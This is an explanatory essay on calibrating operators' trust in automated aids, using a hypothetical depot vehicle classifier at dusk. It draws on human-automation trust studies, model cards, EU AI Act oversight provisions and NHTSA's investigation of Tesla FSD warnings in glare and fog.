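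Operators can also check a label instead of simply accepting or ignoring it. Lee and See note that reliance is often a matter of degree. If there are only two possible labels and the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, the two disagree about 41% of the vehicles at dusk. An operator who walked out to inspect those vehicles and always identified them correctly would still be wrong about the 7% of all the vehicles that both had mislabelled. The true figure would probably be higher, because a van in deep shadow is hard for both to recognise.

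### Looking for camouflaged soldiers

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports the best-known experiments on explaining an aid's errors. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base. Each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second, and the students reported whether it showed a camouflaged soldier. They had an automated aid, which the researchers said worked by detecting contrast.

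The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this loss of trust and increased their reliance on the aid. However, the explanation also increased their reliance on inferior aids, which they would have done better to ignore.

Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, reviews a likely reason why errors did so much damage. Dzindolet and others had proposed that people expect automation to be perfect. An error violates this expectation and is easy to remember, so people underestimate how often the aid is right. For example, an operator may remember two mislabelled vans but forget the forty that the classifier labelled correctly.

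Spain also describes an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), in which people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with a pump that sometimes malfunctioned. Trust fell in proportion to the size of the fault and took time to recover after a severe one. In later work, Lee and Moray compared people's trust in the automation with their confidence in their own manual control. The difference between the two was a better predictor of whether people would hand control to the automation than trust alone, which did not predict it. An explanation that raises trust may therefore have little effect on whether operators rely on the aid when they are very sure of what the window shows, but a large effect when they can barely see the van.

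### A reason for errors and a statement of when they occur

Operators can be told why the aid errs ("The aid looks for contrast, which can mislead it"), when it errs more often ("The aid errs more often at dusk"), or how often it is right at those times ("At dusk the aid is right 65 times in 100"). Only the last statement gives operators a figure to compare with their own accuracy of 80 correct answers in 100.

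A reason alone cannot show whether to rely on an aid, because it may apply equally to a good aid and a bad one. Two contrast detectors could both mistake a dark bush for a soldier, one of them once in 50 slides and the other once in three. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, makes this exact:

odds that the aid is good, after the explanation = odds before × (chance of this explanation if the aid is good ÷ chance of it if the aid is bad)

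If the explanation is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds should not change, but the students' trust still rose.

Their reaction was partly reasonable. An unexplained error might mean that the aid has broken down, and an explanation makes that less likely. An explanation could also help people spot doubtful cases. Someone who knows that the aid can mistake dark bushes for soldiers can look for a bush whenever it reports a soldier. The students had little chance to do this in three quarters of a second, so an operator with half a minute at the gate might benefit more from the same explanation, although the extra time would not show how often the aid is wrong.

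A lighting counterfactual gives an operator more than a reason for the error but less than a full statement of the conditions under which the classifier errs. "The label would have been 'van' with the floodlight on" includes a condition, which the students were not given. But it concerns one photograph, so an operator could reasonably conclude either that the classifier fails on most vans at dusk or that this van was unusual. Adding the classifier's measured accuracy with the floodlight on and off would show which conclusion is right.

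A smaller experiment suggests that explanations can raise trust without improving understanding. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 college students monitor a simulated robot vehicle that accompanied soldiers. One group saw only the robot's current status. A second group also saw information about its reasoning, shown as areas of the terrain that helped or hindered it. A third group saw all of this plus the robot's projected status and the uncertainty of that projection. Trust rose over the session only in the second group. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they answered questions about what the robot was doing.

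The information about uncertainty may have kept trust from rising in the third group, which would be good if the robot warranted caution. With about 15 people in each group, chance could also explain the difference, and it could have hidden a modest gain in understanding. The experiment therefore supports Dzindolet and colleagues only weakly.

A more direct test for the depot would divide operators into four groups. One would be told why the classifier errs, another how accurate it is in each kind of light, a third both, and the last neither. The researchers would then record how often each group relied on the labels by day and at dusk. A rise at both times would mean that operators trusted the classifier more regardless of the light. The useful result would be that operators relied on it more by day and less at dusk.

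### Poor images and stated confidence

Some aids display a confidence level with each answer, which should help operators rely on them selectively. Spain tested this with 115 people who searched for enemy targets in simulated radar images. An aid, described as either an expert or a novice system, advised them whether a target was present and displayed a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%. Some trials had no aid. Participants gave their own answer, how sure they were of it, and how much they trusted the advice.

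The stated confidence and the "expert" label affected trust, how often people followed the advice, and how well they detected targets. The effects were strongest when image quality was poor, plausibly because people who can't check the advice against the image have to judge it by something else. The same may happen at the depot, where the classifier's accuracy and the operator's view both get worse as the light fades. But Spain's images came from radar, which supplies its own illumination, so dim light did not cause their poor quality, and the experiment is only indirect evidence about dusk.

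Higher stated confidence also led people to report more targets that weren't there, as did the expert label. Trust was inappropriate when confidence was low. If the stated confidence was the chance that the advice was right, then in a task with two possible answers, people should have done the opposite of what the aid advised when its confidence was 25%, and advice at 50% was no better than a coin toss.

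Spain concludes that participants used what Lee and See call an analogical strategy instead of an analytical one. An analytical strategy involves working out when the aid performs well, which takes effort, while an analogical strategy involves judging the aid by the category it seems to belong to, such as "expert" or "fairly confident". Operators at a depot that displays "accuracy at dusk: 65%" may therefore read it as "fairly good" and keep relying on the labels, although their own judgement is better. The display could avoid this problem by showing the operator's usual accuracy beside the figure, or by adding an instruction such as "identify vehicles yourself until the floodlight is on".

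### Whether watching a system is enough

Operators may not need explanations of a classifier's inner workings if they mainly need to know how often it is right in each condition. Shen (2022) argues for this view in *Trust in AI*, disagreeing with the many researchers and institutions that regard interpretability, the ability to understand how a model reaches its outputs, as necessary for trust. Shen's examples are doctors, who trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients, who stop checking their pulse once a pacemaker has worked for long enough.

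The argument starts by defining trust in a machine as expecting it to succeed at a particular purpose, which Shen calls a contract. A contract specifies the inputs the machine will face, the task it must do, and what counts as success. For the depot, the contract might be to correctly label at least 90% of vehicles arriving between sunset and full darkness. Trusting the classifier on this contract means making a prediction about its outputs. Anyone who can run the classifier at will can collect its outputs for any photograph, so they don't need to see inside it.

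Shen uses the term "behaviour certificate" for a piece of evidence together with the conclusion it supports. One example is "It labelled 130 of 200 vehicles correctly at dusk, so its accuracy at dusk is about 65%", which shows that the classifier fails the 90% contract. Shen grades certificates from 1 to 5 on correctness, relevance to the contract, and ease of understanding. A mathematical proof, such as a certified range for a brightness formula, may score 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance if the formula doesn't resemble dusk. Early developers of medical models wrongly extended test results from one hospital to others. The depot would make the same mistake if it relied at dusk on an accuracy measured at noon.

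Shen also argues that interpretability alone is not sufficient for trust. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test long ones however carefully they have read the code. The paper's title adds that trust requires running the system, which goes further than the argument, because Shen accepts that knowing a model's inner workings can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple. This is true of the toy classifier, whose formula gives every flip point without running it.

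The main practical objection is that the depot can test its classifier only on photographs it has, and it can't have photographs of freezing fog until the fog arrives. Shen concedes that reaching trust in this way may take enormous effort and that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed. In one of Shen's examples, an analysis of which features mattered showed that a network recognised chocolate sauce by the spoon, which implies that it will mislabel pictures of spoons without sauce. A tester who knows this can collect twenty such pictures instead of thousands at random. In the tank story, if the researchers had suspected that sunny weather was affecting the results, they would have known what to photograph next.

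Dzindolet and colleagues' results raise a different difficulty, because their students watched the aid at work and came to distrust reliable aids. Shen could answer that a few remembered errors are not a behaviour certificate, and that a count of right and wrong answers would have corrected the students' impression. That seems fair, but then access to a system's behaviour is enough only if someone keeps the count and operators use it.

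Shen's position seems right for the operator but too strong for the engineer. An engineer who is told why the classifier errs can design a test and measure its accuracy under a particular condition. The operator has no time to do this between two vans and needs to be given the figure. Counterfactual explanations also fit Shen's scheme more easily than the word "explanation" suggests, because many of them require only running the classifier on changed inputs.

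### Writing down the operating conditions

The simplest way to give operators such figures is a document that lists the conditions in which someone has tested the classifier. Shen recommends summarising certificates in model cards, short standard descriptions of a model and its test results. For the aid in the earlier example, the relevant part might look like this, with invented test numbers:

| Condition at the gate | Vehicles tested | Aid's accuracy | Operator's accuracy | Instruction |
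|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 400 | 95% (± 2) | 80% | Use the label |
| Dusk, floodlight off | 200 | 65% (± 7) | 80% | Decide yourself |
| Dusk, floodlight on | 100 | 90% (± 6) | 80% | Use the label |
| Fog | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Decide yourself |

The row for fog is easy to leave out because there are no results to report, but operators who see no mention of fog may assume that the average applies to it. Such documents also rarely include a column for the operator, since a supplier can't know how well a customer's staff see the gate. The depot would have to measure that itself, perhaps by asking operators to name vehicles before they see the labels.

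Lee and See, in advice listed by Boyce and colleagues, tell designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust, display the aid's past performance, and teach operators the limits of its reliability. Teaching those limits requires telling operators when errors occur. Lee and See also advise showing how the automation works, including its intermediate steps, which is closer to giving a reason for the errors. Dzindolet and colleagues' findings suggest that showing how the aid works without giving its reliability figures could backfire.

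European law requires some of the same information. Article 13 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires suppliers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to provide instructions for use. These must state the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Dim light would be such a circumstance for a system that works from camera images. The article does not clearly require a separate accuracy figure for each kind of light, so a supplier might comply by writing "accuracy may be lower in poor lighting". Operators would learn from this when errors occur, but not whether their own judgement would be better.

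Article 14 requires the supplier to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An explanation that raises trust in good and bad systems alike would help them understand the system's capacities and limitations, but could make it harder for them to stay aware of automation bias.

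Under the Act's original timetable, these articles apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that EU safety law already covers from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so suppliers should check the current consolidated text. A classifier that only distinguishes vans from cars at a private gate probably isn't high-risk. The Act leaves cars largely to separate rules on vehicle approval, so Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to driver assistance.

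### Warnings when the light changes

A document helps only if the operator remembers it at the right moment. Software can instead measure the light continuously and display a warning when the light leaves the tested range. The photograph's average brightness is a poor measure because a camera on automatic exposure keeps it nearly constant. Exposure time and sensor gain would indicate dim light better, and a light meter on the gatepost better still. None of these reliably detects glare from a low sun, but software can calculate the sun's position from the date and time.

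Suppose the warning comes on for 90% of the vehicles that arrive at dusk and, by mistake, for 5% of those that arrive by day, and the operator ignores the label whenever the warning is on. Of every 1,000 vehicles, 220 trigger the warning, 40 of them by mistake, and the operator correctly identifies 911. The operator would correctly identify 890 by always relying on the label and 920 by switching perfectly between relying on it and ignoring it.

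Making the warning more sensitive can undo the benefit. If it came on for 99% of vehicles at dusk and 30% by day, an operator who always obeyed it would get about 884 right, fewer than with no warning. The warning would come on for 18 more vehicles at dusk, but it would also cause the operator to ignore the aid 200 more times by day, when the aid is nearly always right.

Real operators would probably stop obeying such a warning. Spain reviews evidence that false alarms do more damage than missed ones. False alarms make people less willing to respond to the next alarm (the cry-wolf effect), while missed alarms make them less willing to assume that all is well when no alarm sounds. A designer who wants operators to heed the warning therefore has to accept that it will sometimes fail to appear.

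Timing matters as much as accuracy. At the depot, a warning can appear as the van pulls up, because the van waits. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second needs an earlier warning, because the car covers 60 metres in the two seconds the driver might need to look up and start braking.

### Driver assistance in glare and fog

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a warning system of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers and brakes using only cameras, and the driver must supervise it. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when conditions had degraded the cameras' view. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that the investigation was upgraded to an engineering analysis, a more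 detailed stage, in March 2026. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the software had not detected common conditions, such as glare and airborne dust, or had not alerted the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

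The engineering analysis, which is not a finding that the vehicles are defective, covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA plans to examine six further incidents. How much riskier the system is in glare cannot be calculated from these numbers without the distances driven in glare and in clear conditions. NHTSA also believes that crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

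In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for much of what an operating-conditions document would contain. It wants to know the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot detect at all. It also asks how long the system takes to detect poor visibility, how much later the alert comes, and for Tesla's assessment of whether drivers' expectations match what the system can do in such conditions.

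Drivers may have had reason to expect too much of FSD. The letter quotes public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed this would have no reason to watch more closely in glare, so an alert in the last second would be the first sign of a problem.

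The alert became less noticeable in 2024, when an update changed its colour from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers' ability to respond. Tesla may have made the change because frequent loud alerts annoy drivers, who then learn to ignore them. NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility, which can make a car brake for no reason, and whether these changes caused the software to miss more real cases. It requests counts of the software's correct detections, false alarms and misses, the same figures a depot would need to set its own warning. NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply.
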